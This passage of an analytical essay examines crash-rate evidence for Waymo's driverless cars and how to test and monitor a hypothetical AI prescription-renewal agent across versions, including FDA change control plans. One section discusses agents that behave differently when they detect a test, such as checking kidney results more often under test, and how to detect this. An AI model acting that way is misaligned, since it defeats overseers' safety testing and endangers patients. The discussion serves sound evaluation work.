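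Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, which probably makes people look safer than they are. But gaps in police records can also make Waymo look safer than it is. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the officer graded the injury as serious in the police report, and marks it "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* describes a case from June 2026 in Scottsdale, Arizona. An SUV ran into the back of a Waymo that had stopped at a red light, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. A crash like this could be left out of the count for either reason. If Waymo's total had missed three of them, the true count would be six, and the smallest plausible reduction would be 77%.

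The benchmark also describes the average driver, a lower standard than Britain's "careful and competent" driver. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues cite an estimate that sober, rested and attentive drivers crash at two-thirds of the average rate. If that holds for serious crashes, such drivers would have had about 39 of them, and Waymo's reduction relative to those drivers would again be at least 77%.

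No plausible change to the benchmark would erase a difference this big, but for a system only about as good as people, such a change could determine whether it looks better or worse than they are. For example, a benchmark 30% too high would make a car exactly as safe as human drivers look 23% safer.

### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published its own comparison in July 2026. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, looked at about 50 million driverless miles that Waymo drove from 2021 to 2024, and at 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas. They read the companies' descriptions of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) summarises the differences:

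| Area | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% more |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |

The Austin result is very weak evidence because Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there. Two crashes over that distance are consistent with a crash rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

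The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss, because Waymo's 25 crashes there are enough to give a 95% interval of 4% to 58% fewer crashes than human drivers. One likely explanation is that IIHS used the whole urban region, including Oakland, for comparison, while Waymo drove mainly in the city, where people crash more often. Scanlon and colleagues (2023) estimated the human rate in San Francisco County at 5.86 crashes per million miles, more than twice the rate IIHS used. Compared with that rate, Waymo's 25 crashes would be 73% fewer.

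California's records probably also lack many minor human crashes, because police there do not have to report crashes without injuries to the state. In IIHS's data, 53% of human drivers' crashes in San Francisco caused an injury or death, compared with 29% in Phoenix. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than the human rate, although that figure is based on only five crashes.

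IIHS's overall reduction of 68% is smaller than Waymo's 82% mostly because IIHS included crashes that damaged only property. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's figure, even though it accounted for unreported crashes by leaving out Waymo crashes that people would not have reported, instead of raising the human rate.

That approach relies heavily on judgement. The researchers were confident that 25 of the 64 crashes were reportable and included the other 39, which they labelled "maybe". Counting only the 25 would have given a reduction of 88%. The researchers may also have missed reportable crashes, because the companies wrote the descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify similar descriptions and found that they often omit facts the companies recorded elsewhere on the form. The model wrongly classed 18% of airbag crashes as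 not reportable because the description didn't mention the airbag.

IIHS avoided that mistake by treating every airbag crash as reportable. Teoh and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their argument that their method was conservative. Of the crashes they judged not reportable, 16% involved police. Across all companies, about 180 of the 736 crashes involved police, more than the 159 they counted as reportable or possibly reportable.

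Empty cars complicate both comparisons. In 31 of the 64 crashes, the Waymo had nobody inside to injure. Jang found that someone was injured in 28% of the more severe crashes of driverless cars from several companies, compared with 66% of similar crashes with human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars explain only a small part of the overall result.

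Sending an empty car to collect someone puts fewer people at risk, unless the taxis add a lot of traffic. At Waymo's reported crash rates, the taxis would have to drive more than five miles for every mile of human driving they replaced before injury crashes increased.

The two comparisons are not completely independent. Both use mileage that Waymo reported itself, and Teoh and Kidd had worked with Waymo's researchers on the *RAVE checklist* of recommended methods for such studies (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025). But Waymo has published its crash list and mileage, so other researchers can repeat the calculations with different assumptions.

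### Fatal crashes

Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately and says it has not yet driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference in them. A rough calculation seems to support this. At the rate RAND used for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, there would have been about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. A fleet with the same rate would have a 5.2% chance of no deaths over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower.

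However, deaths per mile is the wrong unit. If two cars collide and one person dies, national statistics record one death, but both cars were in a fatal crash. If one were a Waymo, the crash would go on Waymo's record. The national rate also includes freeways. The next table shows how much the choice of rate matters. The last row uses county rates for Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, and the national rate for similar streets elsewhere.

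| Human rate | Expected over Waymo's miles | Chance of none, if Waymo's rate were the same | Chance of three or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (2013) | 3.0 | 5.2% | 66% |
| 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles (2024) | 3.3 | 3.9% | 59% |
| 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, in IIHS's areas without freeways | 6.0 | 0.3% | 15% |
| 1.8 to 4.0 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, by county, without freeways | 7.6 | 0.05% | 6% |

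With the right units, a record of no fatal crashes would already be convincing evidence of a lower fatal-crash rate than human drivers have. But Waymo's count of three serious crashes includes any fatal ones, so between zero and three of them were fatal. If all three were, the results do not rule out a fatal-crash rate as high as that of human drivers.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in any company's reports on fully automated cars between July 2021 and December 2024. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle had hit and killed a pedestrian. In August 2026, a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). That crash happened after the period and outside the five areas that Waymo's figures cover. A fair count would include such crashes even if the Waymo could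 not have avoided them, because the statistics for human drivers include them.

Simulations provide some indirect evidence about deaths. Waymo simulated fatal crashes that people had caused in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But simulating crashes that people caused can't reveal new kinds of crash that only the software would cause.

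The mix of crashes on real roads is better evidence. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, found that the most prominent kinds of fatal crash on city streets were pedestrian collisions, collisions between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle crashes. Waymo has 93% to 97% fewer injury crashes of these kinds than human drivers, so it probably has fewer fatal crashes too. But injury crashes are a surrogate for fatal ones, and the relationship between the two may be different for software.

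Waymo published these fatal-crash benchmarks before reporting any results against them, which makes it harder to pick a favourable comparison later. It still chooses when to report, but committing to report at a particular mileage would remove that choice.

### What justified the release

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, before any of this evidence existed. By then it had logged 6.1 million miles of automated driving with trained operators in the car. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes this as enough to detect moderate to large differences in less severe collisions. Human drivers would have had only about one serious crash over that distance, so the mileage could show almost nothing about serious harm.

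Waymo says it uses its safety case, not its crash record, to decide whether a release is safe enough. The safety case combines evidence about the vehicle, its driving and the company's operations, and compares the results with acceptance criteria that Waymo chose. The public therefore had to rely largely on the company's judgement until road data became available.

The slow start limited the damage that could result if that judgement was wrong. The table shows what would have happened if Waymo's cars had been ten times as dangerous as human drivers. It uses Teoh and colleagues' mileage figures up to 2024, Waymo's total since then, and the current average human rate of serious crashes throughout.

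| Period | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected from people | Serious crashes if Waymo were ten times as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | 0.9 million | 0.2 | 2 |
| 2023 | 9.1 million | 2 | 20 |
| 2024 | 40 million | 9 | 85 |
| January 2025–June 2026 | 221 million | 47 | 470 |

Even if Waymo had had no serious crashes by the end of 2022, its record could not have ruled out a serious-crash rate 15 times that of human drivers. But a fleet with ten times the human rate would have had only about two serious crashes by then. If Waymo had started at its 2025–26 scale, a fleet with that rate would have had about 26 a month.

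Waymo did not always expand cautiously. In 2023, when its evidence was still thin, it drove 17 times as far as in 2022. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions serious enough to report to police in its first million driverless miles. The company had better evidence before its next large increase. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) covered 7.1 million miles up to October 2023, in which Waymo's cars had about 3 injury crashes, compared with 20 expected from human drivers. That was enough to show a reduction of at least 56%, so Waymo had a reasonable basis for expanding in 2024, at least for ordinary injuries.

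Waymo has the most complete data but is also one of the more successful driverless-car companies, so its good record does not show that safety cases and staged releases are reliable in general. Its competitor Cruise took its driverless cars off public roads in October 2023 after one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Cruise's driverless cars had 38 crashes that year that IIHS considered reportable or possibly reportable, but IIHS could not calculate a crash rate because it had no usable mileage for Cruise.

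A low crash rate can also hide a dangerous fault that has not hurt anyone yet. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA began checking in November 2026 whether the repair had worked, since most of the reported incidents had happened after it. Waymo said there had been no collisions. Another recall, in June 2026, covered nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Cars with the same software can share the same fault, so regulators should treat such incidents as a reason to pause an expansion even when the crash rate looks excellent.

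### Counting exposure and harm for other agents

General-purpose AI agents have no comparable record. The Waymo comparison was possible because the company publishes its mileage, federal rules require it to report crashes, and governments already track how far people drive and how often they crash. Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, say it is the only driverless-car company that has published enough for a rigorous comparison.

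News reports are a poor substitute for mandatory reporting. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared California's mandatory driverless-car reports with a database of AI incidents compiled from the media. The pattern of incidents changed at five points in the official reports, and only two of those changes appeared in the media database. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents stayed about the same. Incidents per million miles appeared to fall, but the drop was not statistically significant. Without the mileage, nobody could have told whether the steady count meant that the cars were improving or that companies were driving less.

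For general-purpose agents, exposure should be the easiest part to count, because developers can log every action. Choosing a unit is difficult, though, because drafting an email and transferring someone's savings carry very different risks. Harm is harder to count because it can go unnoticed. A serious crash leaves injured people and damaged cars, but someone whose agent deletes the wrong file may not notice for months. Office workers' mistakes also aren't recorded in a database the way crashes are recorded by police, so researchers would have to measure how often people make the same mistakes that agents make.

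Agents that do one narrow job are easier to track. Pharmacies already record prescriptions and hospitals record admissions, so a state could use these records to follow the renewal agent and clinicians in the same way. Teoh and colleagues asked for driverless-car data with one record per crash, the injury scale police already use, and monthly mileage by place and by whether a person was supervising. The renewal company could report each month how many renewals its agent made, for which class of drug, and whether a physician checked them first. A state that required this from the first supervised patient would have a usable exposure count before it had to decide on wider release.

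## Systems that change after the test

Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many releases of its software, so they don't show how safe the latest release is. The bounds for the renewal agent have the same limitation, because each one describes a single version under a single pattern of use. Four kinds of change can make an old result misleading:

| What changes | Example for the renewal agent | Would the company know? |
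|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the agent | The company moves to a newer language model | Yes, if it controls the timing |
| The agent learns or remembers | The agent keeps notes on each clinic's habits | Only if someone reads the notes |
| Users or surroundings change | A new drug comes onto the market | Only if someone tracks the requests |
| The agent behaves differently when it takes itself to be under test | It checks kidney results more often in tests than in use | Possibly never |

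Changes in an agent's memory are easy to overlook because nobody has to change any code. Suppose the agent's notes slowly fill with bad shortcuts, and its severe failure rate rises steadily from zero to 2 per 10,000 over its first 100,000 renewals. The agent would have a 41% chance of completing a test of 30,000 renewals without a severe failure, but would later fail twice as often as the clinicians. Testers who cleared the notes before every case would miss the problem. The company should test the agent with as many notes as it will have after deployment, or clear the notes regularly once it is deployed.

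An agent that adapts to each clinic also splits into many versions. If 50 clinics handle 5,000 renewals a day between them and each has its own version, each version handles 100 a day and takes 300 days to reach 30,000.

### Versions that expire before the test ends

Even a single version may not last long enough to test. The next table is based on the agent handling 5,000 renewals a day and, in the comparisons, clinicians also handling 5,000 a day.

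| Test | Renewals by the agent | Days to collect them | Days until the last follow-up ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures allowed, limit of 1 per 10,000 | 30,000 | 6 | 96 |
| Comparison with a margin of 1.5, if the agent fails half as often as clinicians | 261,000 | 52 | 142 |
| The same comparison, if they are equally safe | 1.28 million | 256 | 346 |

Suppose a developer released four new models in seven weeks. A company that adopted each one would use each version of its agent for about 12 days. It could collect 30,000 renewals in that time, but it would retire the version 12 weeks before the last follow-up ended.

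A company doesn't have to adopt every new model. If it kept one version for a year, an agent twice as safe as clinicians could pass the comparison with seven months left, while an agent only as safe as clinicians would get its result with less than three weeks left. But patients would go without improvements during that year, and the company couldn't leave a security hole open that long.

### Pooling the records of several versions

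A company that updates often may want to add its versions' records together. Suppose ten versions have each completed 30,000 renewals without a severe failure. By the rule of three, the 300,000 clean renewals show that the average failure rate of the ten versions is below 1 in 100,000. But the bound for the newest version is still 1 in 10,000. If the versions' failure rates are p₁ to p₁₀, the chance that all ten records are clean is about

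e^(−30,000 × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀))

The records therefore limit only the sum of the ten versions' failure rates, to 1 in 10,000. The newest version could account for that whole sum if each of the first nine had a failure rate of zero.

Waymo gives several reasons for pooling its releases. Its mileage has grown so quickly that recent driving makes up most of the total, and dividing the miles into smaller groups would leave too few crashes in each. Waymo also points out that researchers who study automatic emergency braking often pool several manufacturers' systems. It assesses the safety of a new release separately, in its safety case.

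An older total on the company's website makes it possible to check some of this. The table covers crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and compares those in the older total with those since. The second row is calculated by subtraction.

| | Miles | Airbag crashes | Crashes per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older total | 71.1 million | 34 | 0.48 | 71% fewer |
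| Driven since then | 200.2 million | About 46 | 0.23 | 86% fewer |
| All miles to June 2026 | 271.3 million | About 80 | 0.29 | 82% fewer |

Waymo is right that most of the miles are recent, since 74% of them came after the older total. The crash rate roughly halved (95% interval for the fall: 25% to 69%), so chance is an unlikely explanation. Waymo sometimes revises how it counts crashes, which could account for part of the fall. If the fall is real, the pooled figure makes Waymo's recent driving look slightly worse than it was.

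Pooling would do much more harm if a release made the cars more dangerous. Suppose the next release drove 10 million miles and had about 16 airbag crashes, as many as human drivers would have. The pooled reduction would fall only from 82% to 79%. Separate results for that release would make the problem obvious, because the recent rate predicts only about two crashes. The argument about small numbers is therefore weak for airbag crashes, and Waymo could usefully publish them by release. The argument is much stronger for serious crashes, because a release as dangerous as human drivers would have only about two in 10 million miles, and a 12% chance of none.

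Pooling would be easier to defend if an unchanging part of the system kept it safe. Zhao and colleagues mention this as a possible reason to treat a driverless car's crash rate as constant while its machine-learning software changes. They call a constant rate only a first approximation, because new software also changes the mistakes that the unchanging safety system has to catch.

### Extrapolating from earlier repairs

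If each version is safer than the last, a company could try to predict how safe the next one will be. Software engineers do this with reliability growth models, which assume that every failure reveals a fault and that developers then try to fix it. The models use the growing gaps between failures to predict the next gap.

Zhao and colleagues applied eight such models to 51 months of Waymo's road tests, in which the company reported 528 takeovers by safety drivers. Waymo gave only monthly totals, so the researchers placed the takeovers at random within each month and repeated this to see whether the placement affected the results. After each takeover, the models predicted how far the cars would drive before the next one.

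The predictions differed, and most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. The researchers checked this by comparing each model's stated probabilities with what happened. When a model gives a 30% chance that the next takeover will come within a certain distance, the takeover should come within that distance about 30% of the time. They then used each model's past errors to correct its later predictions. After this correction, four of the five models they showed in detail gave similar medians of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next takeover.

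The method is useful for planning tests, but Zhao and colleagues warn against using it to decide whether a safety-critical system is safe enough. Accurate past predictions do not guarantee that the most important prediction, made just after the latest change, will also be accurate.

Suppose the renewal agent was repaired after each severe failure, and the gaps between failures were 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 renewals. If the trend continued, the next gap would be about 16,000 renewals. If the last repair introduced a fault that causes a severe failure every 500 renewals, that prediction would not change until somebody discovered the next failure. Until then, at 5,000 renewals a day, the agent would cause ten severe failures a day.

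### Drift through successive comparisons

A company may prefer to compare each version with the one it replaces, so that it doesn't need a new group of clinicians every time. But if each version may fail 10% more often than the last, the agent could pass every comparison and still fail 2.6 times as often as the original after ten updates (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6). The table shows the highest failure rate per 10,000 renewals that each rule allows if the original agent is as safe as the clinicians.

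| Each new version may be | After 1 update | After 5 updates | After 10 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% worse than the last version | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 50% worse than the last version | 1.5 | 7.6 | 58 |
| 50% worse than the clinicians | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The first rule isn't practical for severe failures. Testing an equally safe version with a margin of 10% would require about 23 million renewals in each arm, which would take almost 13 years at 5,000 a day. Companies would have to use wider margins, which allow faster drift.

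Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for software that classifies patients as having a disease or not. They allowed an update to be up to 5 percentage points worse at detecting sick patients or at clearing healthy ones, as long as it was better at the other task.

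In one simulation, each update made one of two measures 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next. Each update looked like a fair trade, but every two consecutive updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. When the simulated regulator compared updates only with the last approved version, both measures ended up significantly worse than at the start. Comparing each update with every version approved so far kept this decline under control.

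Comparing updates only with the original version also caused trouble. In another simulation, the proposed updates improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and better. The original was soon so easy to match that this rule worked much like approving everything. It gave the worst average performance, while comparing updates with the last version gave the best.

A fixed human baseline has the same weakness. With a ratio margin of 1.5, an agent that once failed 0.2 times per 10,000 renewals could still pass while failing almost 1.5 times, more than seven times as often. But it could not get worse than that and pass, however many updates the company made. The human baseline is therefore the better limit for severe failures. The company can use the best earlier version as a second standard for ordinary mistakes, which are common enough to compare between versions.

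Feng and colleagues studied only software that gives doctors information, not software that prescribes treatment. They mostly assumed that the patient population stays the same. They consider it extremely difficult to control the error rate if changes in that population keep altering which version of the software is better.

The human baseline will also become harder to measure as the agent takes over the clinicians' work. If clinicians were left with 500 renewals a day, collecting a new human arm of 1.28 million renewals would take seven years. A regulator should therefore measure the clinicians' failure rate while they still do most of the renewals.

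### The FDA's change control plans

Medical device regulators have already had to decide which software updates need a new review. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device, so the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without applying again. The current guidance for AI devices, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, how they will be developed and tested, and the likely effects of the changes. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the guidance also covers labelling and explains when a change still needs a new application.

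In the December 2024 version of this guidance, the FDA recommended several safeguards that would also suit AI agents:

- The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified version.
- It chooses the statistical tests and pass marks in advance.
- It keeps the test data away from the people who develop the update.
- If an update fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the update.
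- The manufacturer explains how it will track harm after each update, and whether it can return devices to an earlier version.

The first safeguard addresses drift by comparing an update with the original device. In one of the FDA's invented examples, a manufacturer wants its hospital monitor to give fewer false alarms. The update must reduce them significantly while keeping the monitor's ability to detect patients in danger within a noninferiority margin of the original's.

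As an exception to the rule on failed updates, the manufacturer may test again if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable if, say, someone loaded the wrong files, but every repeat gives a bad update another chance to pass. An outside body should approve any repeat before it happens.

The FDA wants plans to contain a limited number of specific changes that manufacturers can test, and the device has to keep its intended use. A similar plan for the renewal agent could cover an updated list of drug interactions or records from another pharmacy chain. A new language model would not fit well in such a plan, because it could change the agent's decisions in any type of case. An agent with a new model should count as a new agent unless the company can show otherwise.

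Fibresolve, an AI system made by the company IMVARIA, shows how such a plan works in practice. It reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Its developers compared it with the version the FDA had authorised, using the same 300 patients for both. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, reported the results:

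| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it detected | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 | −1.2 to +9.1 |
| Patients without it whom it cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 | −0.5 to +3.7 |

The margin allowed a loss of 10 points on each measure, so version 2 passed easily. Its gain in detection came from only three more patients out of 83. Version 2 also had to meet the original device's fixed goals of more than 30% for detection and more than 80% for the other measure. These goals limit drift, because a version that lost the full 10 points on detection would only just meet the 30% goal.

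Using the same patients made the comparison precise, since the two versions disagreed about only ten of them. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that reusing patients is far more efficient than running a new clinical study for every revision, but acknowledge that it isn't independent validation. If IMVARIA tested every later version on these 300 patients, it could choose versions that happen to suit them. A regulator also learns almost nothing about rare harm from this design. A 10-point margin on the renewal agent's failure rate would allow 1,000 extra severe failures per 10,000 renewals.

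Few manufacturers had adopted change control plans by 2024. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised that year. The agency planned to finish guidance on these plans for medical devices in general in fiscal year 2026, according to its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*.

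### Reviewing the cases where two versions disagree

Software developers run regression tests, which repeat old cases after an update to check that nothing has stopped working. The renewal company could do the same so that some of the evidence about an old version also applies to the new one.

A severe failure requires a bad renewal. If two versions make the same decision about a request, the new one can't do more harm there than the old one. An update can therefore add severe failures only where the new version would renew a prescription that the old one would have refused or handed to a physician, or would renew it for longer:

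new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of severe failures in those cases

Suppose the company runs both versions on 100,000 past requests and finds 1,000 such cases. Physicians with the patients' full records review all 1,000 and find none that would have caused a severe failure. By the rule of three, the update adds at most 0.3 severe failures per 10,000 requests, with 95% confidence. If the old version's bound was 1 per 10,000, also with 95% confidence, the new version's is about 1.3, with at least 90% confidence. The company gets this result from 1,000 reviews, without treating another 30,000 patients or waiting 90 days.

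The reviewers have to judge what would have happened to each patient, and the past requests have to resemble future ones. The method works best for short, simple decisions. Two versions of an agent that writes software may take different steps from the start, so reviewers would have to check almost every case. Even for renewals, ten updates in a row could raise the bound from 1 to 4 per 10,000. The company can avoid this build-up by comparing each update with the version it tested in full, although the two will disagree more often as updates accumulate.

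### Agents that respond to being tested

If an agent behaves differently once the test is over, no finite number of test cases can put a limit on its failure rate in deployment. Such a change is an extreme violation of the transport assumption.

Developers can search an agent's written reasoning for remarks that it may be in a test. Suppose they find such remarks in 30% of the 30,000 clean renewals. A cautious tester would exclude those cases, which raises the bound from 1 to about 1.4 per 10,000. This correction is incomplete because an agent may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. The excluded cases may also be the most unusual ones, where a severe failure is most likely.

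A better check is to compare common behaviour in tests and in use. If the agent looks up kidney results in 99% of test cases but only 95% of real ones, 1,000 cases of each would be enough to show the difference. The company should then stop relying on the test until it can explain the gap. If the two rates were similar, that would be mildly reassuring, but it wouldn't show that the agent behaves the same way in the rare cases that matter most.

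### Monitoring and withdrawal

Records from actual use avoid the problem of artificial tests, but they arrive after patients have been exposed. The company can limit the harm by giving each new version only a small share of the work at first. Suppose an update causes ten severe failures per 10,000 renewals, and each takes 30 days to put the patient in hospital. By the time the first patient was admitted, the agent would have made about 150 of these failures at 5,000 renewals a day, compared with about four at 100 a day.

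A company can detect a change in the mix of patients much sooner than a change in the failure rate. If the share of its 5,000 daily requests involving blood thinners rose from 5% to 6%, it would see the increase within a day or two. It could then send the extra requests to physicians while it checked whether its old results still applied. If it counted only hospital admissions, it would take months to detect the same problem.

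Somebody outside the company also needs the power to withdraw a version. The independent committee that can stop the original test could keep this role after release, with a harm rule that restarts for every update. The company would have to keep the previous version ready to run. It would also have to keep physicians ready to take over if that version was no longer safe either, for example because it lacked information about a drug that came onto the market after its release.

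If the company withdrew the software, a patient who had received a 90-day supply the day before would still be taking the medicine. The company therefore needs a record of which version approved each renewal and a way to reach every affected patient.
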